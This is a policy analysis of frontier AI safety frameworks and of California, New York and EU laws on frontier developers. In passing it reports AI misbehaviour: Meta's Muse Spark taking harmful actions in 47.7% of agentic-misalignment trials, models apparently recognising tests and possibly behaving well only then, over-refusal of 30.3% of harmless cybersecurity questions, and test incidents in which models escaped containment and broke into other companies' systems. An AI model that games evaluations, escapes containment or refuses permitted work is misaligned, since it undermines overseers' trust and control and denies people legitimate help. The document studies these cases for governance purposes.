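Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 (*Introducing Muse Spark*). Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, published the same day, presented the new framework and the model's safety report together, but the report is dated 28 April. Unless Meta had posted an earlier version, the public used the model for almost three weeks before outsiders could examine the evidence for releasing it. Google took about as long to publish its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Like the pledges, Meta's framework leaves it unclear whether 20 days is "timely".

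Meta also offered the successor, Muse Spark 1.1, to outside developers through an API, which lets them build the model into their own software. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, dated 9 July 2026, contains the model's ratings.

| Domain | Muse Spark, before safeguards | Muse Spark 1.1, before safeguards | Both models, after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | High | High | Moderate or lower |
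| Cybersecurity | Moderate or lower | High not ruled out | Moderate or lower |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

Muse Spark's high rating came from its scoring well above human experts on biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and from direct tests of tasks that might slow an attacker down. In response, Meta added refusals, systems to detect persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' activity over time.

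When Meta ran BioTIER, a test built around hazardous biology requests, its system refused or answered safely 98.0% of the time, compared with 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison favors Meta because Meta tested its own deployed product with all its filters, but tested the rival models through cloud services, without any extra filters their makers use in their own apps.

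Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of the Cybench hacking exercises at the first attempt, up from 65.4% for the original. On CyScenarioBench, which has longer and more realistic tasks, it scored only 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 scored 26.0%. Meta still declined to rule out a high rating. This caution made sense because developers could now combine the model with their own tools.

Heavy safeguards also block harmless requests. In April, the default mode of Meta AI refused 30.3% of harmless cybersecurity questions, compared with 11.0% for the underlying model alone. Programmers who pay for a coding tool will notice such refusals, while most people who chat with an assistant on a social network will not, so Meta has more reason to loosen these filters as it sells to developers.

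The weakest result in April concerned loss of control. In Agentic Misalignment, a test of whether models take harmful actions when working on their own, Muse Spark did so in 47.7% of trials. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Muse Spark's score was just within the 50% that Meta's framework gives as an example of the highest acceptable score for a model with certain abilities. Meta published that limit on the day it launched the model, though there is no evidence that it chose the figure to fit the model. A limit that allows harmful actions in half of all trials offers little protection. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 1.1%.

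### Models that notice the test

That improvement is hard to interpret because Muse Spark often detected that it was being tested, and a model might behave well only when it detects a test. Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tests models for deception, found the highest rate of this "evaluation awareness" it had observed in any model.

Meta measured how often Muse Spark wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated. The model did so in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% of samples from internal ones. The difference suggests that the model had learned what well-known tests look like, perhaps because its training data included material about them. The rate was close to zero on Meta's internal tests of dangerous capabilities.

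Meta then checked whether the awareness changed the model's behaviour and found evidence that it did in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to launch. This supports the chemical, biological and cybersecurity ratings fairly well. Meta's claims about the model's honesty and general good behaviour have weaker support, because more of the evidence for them comes from public tests.

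Counting written suspicions also misses cases where a model recognises a test without writing anything about it. Meta acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could shape its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out. Muse Spark scored 29.3% on a Google DeepMind test of situational awareness, which measures how well a model understands its own circumstances, and version 1.1 scored 55.1%. The fall in harmful actions from 47.7% to 1.1% may show that Meta's training worked, but it may also be partly because the newer model was better at recognising a public test. Unfamiliar tests and monitoring of the model in real use would help to distinguish between these explanations.

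The April report contains much less about the everyday harms of a consumer service. It covers Meta's policies on harmful content across many languages and media, but Meta withheld the numerical results and reported only how they compared with internal thresholds. The report therefore doesn't show how often Meta AI breaks Meta's own content rules, although it gives Muse Spark's exact score on a virology test.

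### The test incident

On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. The model was Muse Spark 1.1, according to a letter to Meta from the US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026). In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", an outside testing company, which had accidentally given the model internet access.

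Meta told Osmonbekov that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective (*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, 2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that helps others manage software flaws, was surprised that the developers had not been monitoring such tests in real time. Blunt Rochester asked Meta to answer by 7 September whether anyone had been monitoring the tests in real time, who could authorise tests with reduced safeguards, and whether Meta had informed the government.

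The incident exposes a gap in the framework, which lists a model's escape from the environment meant to contain it only as a subject for research and sets no threshold for it. Less than a month before the incident, Meta had rated the model's loss-of-control risk "moderate or lower", but that rating concerned Meta's ability to evaluate and monitor the model. The rating was therefore compatible with what happened, though a reader could easily have taken it to mean that such an event was unlikely.

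Any company that tests models for hacking ability risks an incident like this, including through contractors, so Meta's size as a platform had little to do with it. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported similar incidents in the preceding weeks, and all of them happened in tests before any customer was involved. One relevant duty in the framework is that Meta should promptly update a model's report if a major incident or other change in circumstances materially alters its earlier assessment.

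### Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* are much shorter than Meta's. METR included both in its December 2025 comparison of twelve policies. The details below come from the 2025 versions.

Amazon set three "critical capability thresholds". The first is expert-level help that would let a non-expert reliably make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is help that would let a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new software flaws and automate their exploitation. The third is full automation of AI research. If a model crosses a threshold, Amazon will not deploy it without appropriate safeguards. The testers report their findings to the head of the team that developed the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leadership approves the safeguards before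 deployment.

Microsoft tracks similar weapons and cyber risks, as well as advanced autonomy, a model's ability to carry out long and complex tasks by itself. It first runs general tests on its most advanced models, then assesses those that show frontier abilities more deeply and rates their risk as low, medium, high or critical. The executives responsible for AI governance, or people they appoint, decide whether to deploy a model. Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk, which is a firmer commitment than the wording Meta adopted in 2026.

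Amazon and Microsoft also sell other firms' models through their clouds, but their frameworks cover those models much less fully. Amazon's commitment applies to frontier models that Amazon developed, and Microsoft's assessments centre on its own models. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon or GPT through Microsoft, the main safety framework for the model is therefore Anthropic's or OpenAI's. The cloud companies' terms of use prohibit harmful activity, but these terms are separate from the frameworks' risk thresholds.

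This division of labour can work if the developer has good safeguards and they still apply when another company hosts the model. For example, when Meta's researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 through Amazon's cloud, the model refused so many chemical and biological questions that they could not give it a meaningful capability score. Filters that a developer runs only in its own app would not cover access through another company's cloud.

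Open-weight models are a harder case. The developer may have no safety framework, and once the model is in a cloud catalogue, the cloud company can see who is using it but the developer usually cannot. The cloud company could test the most capable models before listing them, or require evidence that someone else has done so. This would be a fairly natural extension of the 2025 frameworks.

### Comparison with Anthropic and OpenAI

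Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their policies before most platforms did, and the later frameworks share much of their structure. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed all twelve policies on the same 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. The table compares the five companies' policies.

| Company and version | Main risk areas | Who decides |
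|---|---|---|
| Meta, version 2 (2026) | Chemical and biological, cyber, loss of control | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Amazon (2025) | Weapons, cyber, automated AI research | Senior leadership |
| Microsoft (2025) | Weapons, cyber, autonomy | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Weapons, automated AI research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
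| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |

At all three companies, the company's own executives decide whether a model is safe enough to sell. The frameworks contain little evidence that the companies' other sources of income make it easier for them to delay a model than it is for a developer whose whole business depends on the next one.

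Promises to stop have weakened at both kinds of company. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its safety framework and dropped its unilateral commitment to halt training if its safeguards fell behind. Meta removed the word "Stop" from its framework about six weeks later. Competition is the most likely common cause, since all these companies fear that holding back alone would mainly benefit their rivals.

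The companies differ more clearly on internal use. A company's own staff may use a powerful model for months before the public does, including to build its successor. Meta promises to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use regularly and to send summaries to "relevant authorities" where appropriate, but it commits to publishing a report only for models it releases. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers some agents that only its own staff use, if they substantially advance what AI can do. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of policy proposals for the whole industry, argues that developers should publish a risk report at least every six months, which would give the public some information about models that are not yet on sale.

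Anthropic went further in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. The effect may be slight, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

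Even so, Meta's framework has no comparable step. It restricts further development only when a model reaches the critical level, which neither Muse Spark nor version 1.1 did. Running a social network does not prevent Meta from adopting a waiting period for internal use or publishing its internal risk reports. Meta also declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Its business did not require that choice either, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google signed.

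Some differences follow from the companies' businesses. Meta's framework covers mass fraud, including software that runs tens of thousands of realistic social media accounts. Meta is well placed to detect these accounts because it owns the networks where they operate. Amazon and Microsoft must decide what to do about models they host but did not train, a question that hardly arises for Anthropic. Releasing open weights is also partly a commercial choice. Patience interprets Meta's open models as a way to reach people on hardware that Meta does not control.

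The case of controlled deployments is less clear. Large consumer services typically try new versions on a share of their users, but OpenAI now has more than a billion users, so a test on 1% of them would also reach over 10 million people. Meanwhile, Meta has moved towards the developers' business. In October it launched its most capable models, described in its *Muse Wonder* (2026), to programmers first, through its API and coding tool. The consumer app was to follow, starting with paying subscribers.

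## California and New York laws on frontier developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework. It became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to companies based on the models they train, so a company that only sells or hosts other firms' models has no duties under them, however many people it reaches.

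### Who SB 53 covers

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification, so a model can become a frontier model after its release. For example, if a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version is a frontier model. The statute doesn't mention computation used to generate synthetic training data, which the European Commission's guidelines count.

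The laws are more lenient toward companies that modify someone else's model. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold. If a platform company adds 10^24 operations of training to an open-weight model that another firm trained with 2 × 10^26, the result probably counts as a frontier model, because the total includes the original run. But the platform company supplied only about 0.5% of the computation, so on the most natural reading it is not a frontier developer and has none of a frontier developer's obligations. The same wording matters for Apple's use of Gemini.

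Because intention is enough, a company's duties can begin during training, well before release. These duties also have no expiry date, so a company that has trained a frontier model appears to remain a frontier developer.

The Act divides frontier developers into two tiers by revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed a lower threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups.

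Large platform companies easily pass the $500 million revenue test. Meta's revenue was about $165 billion in 2024. The Act counts revenue from all sources, including advertising, phones and groceries. It also counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that have the same controlling owner. The Act counts Google DeepMind's revenue with the rest of Alphabet's, and xAI's with SpaceX's, so a platform company can't stay below the threshold by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with little revenue. A large platform company is therefore either in the upper tier or outside the Act, depending only on compute.

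### What a covered company must do

Some of the duties attach to the company, and others arise afresh with each model or incident.

| Duty | Who owes it | What it attaches to | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The company, for all its frontier models | Review yearly; publish material changes within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Each new or substantially modified frontier model | No later than deployment |
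| Incident report | All frontier developers | Each critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | The company, for all its frontier models | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
| No false or misleading statements | All frontier developers | The company | At all times |
| Whistleblower protection | All frontier developers, with an anonymous channel at large ones | The company | At all times |

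The framework must describe how the company sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and handles risks from internal use of its models. The Act sets no minimum standard for any of these, so a company could comply by fully describing a weak approach, though it would violate the Act if it then failed to follow that framework.

This gives a framework's wording legal weight that it lacked under the Seoul pledge. A covered company must keep a promise to stop development for as long as the promise stays in its framework. It can remove the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Meta's change from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" would be lawful on those terms.

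The framework covers only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Most harms on a social network or in a companion app fall outside this definition, and California has a separate law on chatbots.

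Frontier developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a model, whereas the voluntary pledges set no deadline. Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses, languages and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. If Muse Spark exceeded 10^26 operations, Meta had to publish at least a summary on launch day rather than three weeks later, though a short model card would have been enough.

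It is less clear whether the deadline applies to Meta's "controlled deployments" to a share of its users. The Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, which seems to cover such a trial. But it exempts access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. A company could plausibly claim the exemption for an A/B test, even one with 10 million people. The claim would be weaker if the test group used the model as an ordinary product for months.

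### Incidents and enforcement

Developers report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. An incident is generally reportable only if it causes catastrophic harm, or if the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model causes death or injury. The one exception is when a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring. This is reportable even if no one is hurt, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

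These definitions proved too narrow within months. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the incident fell outside SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called its narrow scope a mistake. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack. The break-in by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 would probably not have been reportable either, since Meta disclosed no injuries or damage on a catastrophic scale.

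The summaries cover internal use of models, and Meta's framework does not commit the company to report publicly on that subject. Companies send the summaries to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, and the public can't obtain them under California's records law. From January 2027 the Office must publish a yearly report on incidents, with details anonymised and combined. The state may therefore learn much more than the public about models that companies use only in-house.

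Frontier developers may not make false statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers also may not make false statements about following their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, even if they turn out to be wrong.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a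 report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

The Act's whistleblower protections cover danger from any general-purpose model a frontier developer makes, including models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. An employee at a company with one frontier model is therefore protected when reporting danger from a small model that runs on phones. At a company with no frontier model, an employee making the same report would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

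The penalties are modest for companies of this size. A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. In 2024, Meta took in $1 million of revenue about every three minutes. Publicity and the risk of a lawsuit are probably stronger deterrents than the fine.

### Which platform companies have a framework

Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI already had frontier safety policies when the Act took effect. Apple did not, and it does not appear to have published one since.

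The same five companies had already promised at Seoul to publish a policy, so publishing one doesn't show that a company is subject to SB 53. But Meta's revised framework of April 2026 matches the Act in several places. It uses the 10^26 operations figure, provides for giving authorities summaries of internal risks, and plans an anonymous channel for staff. California's law was probably one reason for the revision.

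Apple's lack of a framework is lawful if Apple has never trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that stays silent is out of scope or in breach, because the Act creates no public register of frontier developers and doesn't require companies to disclose their training compute. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the Act, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the decisions that will shape for years how California manages risk.

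### Capable models below the threshold

Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, and many took "considerably less", a phrase that backslashN quotes. This disclosure puts the compute test in doubt.

Suppose a company has trained six highly capable models, one above the threshold and five below it. The large model makes the company a frontier developer, so it needs a framework, whistleblower protections and truthful public statements. But the framework has to cover only the large model, and the company doesn't have to produce transparency reports for the other five. If it had used only 9 × 10^25 operations to train each model, it would have no duties under SB 53, even with a billion users.

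Developers add a great deal of capability after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's post. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than o3 but scored lower on the index, 137 to 149. Small gaps between index scores mean little because the scores came from different test set-ups. California's SB 53 counts the computation used in later training, but an operation in later training may add far more capability than one in pretraining.

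Better methods also reduce the compute needed to match an existing model. Vladimir Nesov, the commenter on backslashN's post, guesses that advances in 2026 tripled what developers get from the same pretraining compute. If he is right, a model that needed 3 × 10^26 operations at the start of the year could later be matched with about 10^26, the threshold. A fixed threshold would then miss more models at each level of capability every year.

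To address this problem, the Act requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions. The threshold stays at 10^26 until the legislature votes to change it. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers were covered, but legislators removed that power, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

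### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a set of agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the act as covering frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. That includes any frontier model in a nationwide consumer product.

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the New York legislature's original bill defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. It also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The amendments replaced this definition with California's, which has no such rule for distilled models. That rule may be the most important provision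 removed for platform companies, because distillation is a common way to make a model small enough for a phone or cheap enough for a free service.

The amended law has California's two tiers and most of its duties, but it differs in three main ways:

- The regulator is the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. It has broad powers to write rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes.
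- Developers must file disclosures with the state (described in Davis Polk's *New York joins California*), so New York will have a list of companies that consider themselves covered. In California, outsiders have to search company websites.
- Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, under the terms Hochul announced when she signed the bill. California allows 15 days in most cases.

New York's fines are no more of a deterrent to a platform company than California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports a cap of $1 million per violation.

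New York's rulemaking power may matter more than the differences in wording between the two states' laws, because a regulator can respond to a new kind of incident without waiting for a new statute. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

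### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that the law should identify risky companies by their spending on AI research rather than risky models by their compute. Several of SB 53's duties already apply to the company, so the dispute is mainly about what triggers them. A spending test would cover a developer whose best models fell just below a compute threshold. It would also suit risks that aren't tied to any one released model, such as poor security or the use of AI to build more AI.

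SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is a California bill introduced on 7 December 2026 that would create a class of "very large frontier developers". According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a company belongs to this class if it has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, counting computing and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. The bill would limit the share of computing that these companies devote to this research and make them wait before using a new model in that research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors.

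A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would use a longer list of criteria to determine which companies it covers. The size criteria include a valuation above $10 billion, $500 million a year in revenue from AI-enabled products, and 500 employees working on AI. A company must also develop, or have operational control over, a system above a capability threshold that a new state commission would set, according to a summary by California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). Unlike SB 53, this wording could cover a platform company that runs a powerful model it did not train.

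| Law or proposal | Test of the company | Test of the model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Revenue above $500 million, for the upper tier | More than 10^26 operations |
| SB 27 | More than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research | At least one model above 10^25 operations |
| Ballot initiative | Valuation, capital, spending, revenue, compute or staff | Capability above a level set by a commission |

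Tests based on a company's finances can cover companies that are wealthy but not dangerous. Revenue is the worst measure for large platform companies because they all exceed the threshold, including any that train only small models. Research spending separates them better, but someone has to decide which spending counts. A social network employs thousands of engineers to rank posts and choose advertisements, and it could describe some frontier research as ordinary product work. Licence fees are also a problem, because a company that rented a frontier model for $1 billion a year would apparently have no spending that counts under SB 27.

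Spending tests also miss small companies with dangerous models. If training keeps getting cheaper, more companies will be able to build models that once required a very large budget. A capability test would cover them, and Anthropic's proposals for pacing AI development rely partly on such evaluations. But developers can't measure a model's capabilities before they train it. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to favour definitions that outsiders can verify and that let a company know early whether it is covered. Compute thresholds give earlier notice than capability tests.

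Lowering the compute threshold is the simplest alternative. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 set the threshold at 10^25 operations. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. His objection applies much less to SB 27, whose spending test would exclude nearly all start-ups. Combining a low compute threshold with a high spending threshold therefore seems better than either alone for the companies discussed here, although it would leave a small developer with a dangerous model unregulated.

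California may also go beyond disclosure. In November 2026 the state government recommended minimum safety standards, compulsory independent testing, broader incident reporting and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Most of these recommendations would need new legislation. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects a second bill introduced on 7 December, AB 1, to pass in something like its present form and considers it closer to what SB 53 should have been. Mowshowitz also endorses SB 27, but expects some very good objections to its main provisions.

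### Federal preemption

Under a doctrine called preemption, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject altogether. As of early December 2026, Congress has not used this power against SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

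A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would create a federal framework and suspend state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years after enactment. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), and the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the Office of Emergency Services can let developers meet California's incident-reporting rules by following federal ones that are at least as strict.

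Because the draft focuses on model development, as written it could suspend most of the obligations that platform companies have as developers under SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would probably leave in place many state laws on how they run their services.

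## The EU AI Act along the supply chain

The EU's AI Act covers more of the supply chain than the laws of California and New York. It sets duties for companies that train general-purpose models, companies that build products on them, and businesses that use those products in their work. A company that buys all its models therefore has obligations in Europe, but they are much lighter than its supplier's.

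### From training to phone

Suppose an American laboratory trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. A phone maker licenses the model, adjusts it a little and builds it into an assistant. A travel agency then uses the assistant to make promotional videos. Under the Act, the laboratory is the provider of a model, and the phone maker is the provider of an AI system, which is the finished product. The travel agency is a deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity.

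| Stage | Responsible company | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Training passes 10^25 operations | Laboratory | Notify the Commission; test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model |
| A general-purpose model goes on the EU market | Laboratory | Keep technical documentation; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content |
| Another company builds on the model | Laboratory | Explain the model's abilities, limits and technical requirements |
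| The assistant goes on sale | Phone maker | Tell users they are dealing with AI; mark generated content so that software can detect it |
| A business uses the assistant | Travel agency | Label deepfakes and some published texts |

The laboratory must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model's training computation passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Developers plan the computation for a training run in advance, so the laboratory will usually know well before the model is finished. It may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

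Systemic risk is broader than the "catastrophic risk" in California's SB 53. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but also harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The last two are closer to the everyday harms of a consumer service with hundreds of millions of users.

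The basic duties apply to general-purpose models of any size. The threshold for counting as general-purpose, 10^23 floating-point operations of training compute, is only indicative, and a model trained with less can qualify if it competently performs a wide range of tasks. Providers that placed models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

The laboratory prepares two sets of documents. The first is for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and covers the model's design, training, testing, computation and energy use. The second is for companies that build on the model, and the laboratory has to supply it without being asked. It covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements, and the type and origin of the training data. The Commission's list for the second set does not include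 the results of tests for dangerous abilities, so a phone maker may have to negotiate for them. If the laboratory withholds something it has to supply, the phone maker can complain to the AI Office through a dedicated channel.

Developers of free and open-source models can skip both sets of documents, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemption requires a licence that lets anyone use, change and distribute the model without payment, and it does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. An open-weight model such as Meta's Muse Glimmer therefore qualifies only if its licence grants these rights.

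### Who counts as the model's provider

A platform company cannot avoid the Act's duties for general-purpose models by keeping its model in-house. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that, under the Act's preamble, a general-purpose model that a company trains and sells only as part of its own product is treated as if the company had placed it on the market separately. The Commission also treats a model used only internally as placed on the market if the internal process is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. On that reading, a social network that trained a general-purpose model only to moderate posts could have to produce the full set of required documents.

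According to the law firm Freshfields, when several companies develop a model together, the provider is usually the group's coordinator but can be the group itself. Who counts as the provider is therefore open to dispute in joint projects such as Apple's with Google.

Responsibility can also move down the chain. The trade site PPC Land reported that the original developer remains responsible for a model unless it explicitly excludes distribution in the EU. If it does, a company that still builds the model into a product for Europeans becomes the model's provider. The law firm Paul Weiss describes this exclusion as a possible safe harbour for developers with no interest in Europe. A phone maker that uses such a model in products for Europeans takes on duties it may be unable to meet, because it has never seen the training data.

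### The one-third rule

The phone maker in the example adjusted the model before using it. In the guidelines that the European Commission published on 18 July 2025, a company that modifies another firm's model becomes a provider itself if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is computation. If C is the training compute of the original model and M is the compute used for the modification, the company becomes a provider when

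M > C ÷ 3

The laboratory's model took 3 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold is 10^25. If the phone maker uses 3 × 10^23 operations for its adjustments, that is 1% of the original compute and far below the threshold.

For an ordinary dense model, the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D relates training compute (C) to the number of parameters (P) and training tokens (D). If the phone maker retrains the whole model without changing its size, P cancels out. The company then becomes a provider only if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that is over 3.3 trillion. A more typical company dataset of 1 billion tokens would be 0.01% of the original.

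If a company does not know C and cannot estimate it, the company uses a third of 10^25 when the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 when it does not.

| Compute of the original model | Line if the modifier knows this figure | Line if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
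| 2 × 10^26 | 6.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

In the second row, the threshold is 60 times lower for a company that cannot find out how much compute was used to train the model. Providers must include this figure in their documentation for the AI Office, but it is missing from the Commission's list of information for companies that build on the model. A careful buyer should therefore ask for the contract to include it.

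A modifier that crosses the compute threshold usually has to document only its own changes and the new training data. If the model has systemic risk, however, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Few modifiers will cross the threshold for such models, because even the lower one, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is about 18 times the estimated compute used to train an entire 3-billion-parameter phone model.

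The rule does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission treats a developer's own later training as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computation it uses. The rule also barely addresses companies that train a separate model on the outputs of another company's model. Such a company has made a new model and is its provider in the ordinary way.

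The one-third compute threshold spares the great majority of companies that build on existing models, as the Commission intended, but it is a poor measure of danger. Retraining an open model to stop refusing harmful requests takes only a tiny fraction of the original compute. Such a change could significantly alter the model's systemic risk, which is the underlying test, while falling far below the threshold. It is unclear whether the test or the threshold would prevail. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

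### The finished assistant

The phone maker has duties for the assistant whether or not it modified the model. Since 2 August 2026, it has had to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. It must also put machine-readable marks in generated text, sound, images and video. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor.

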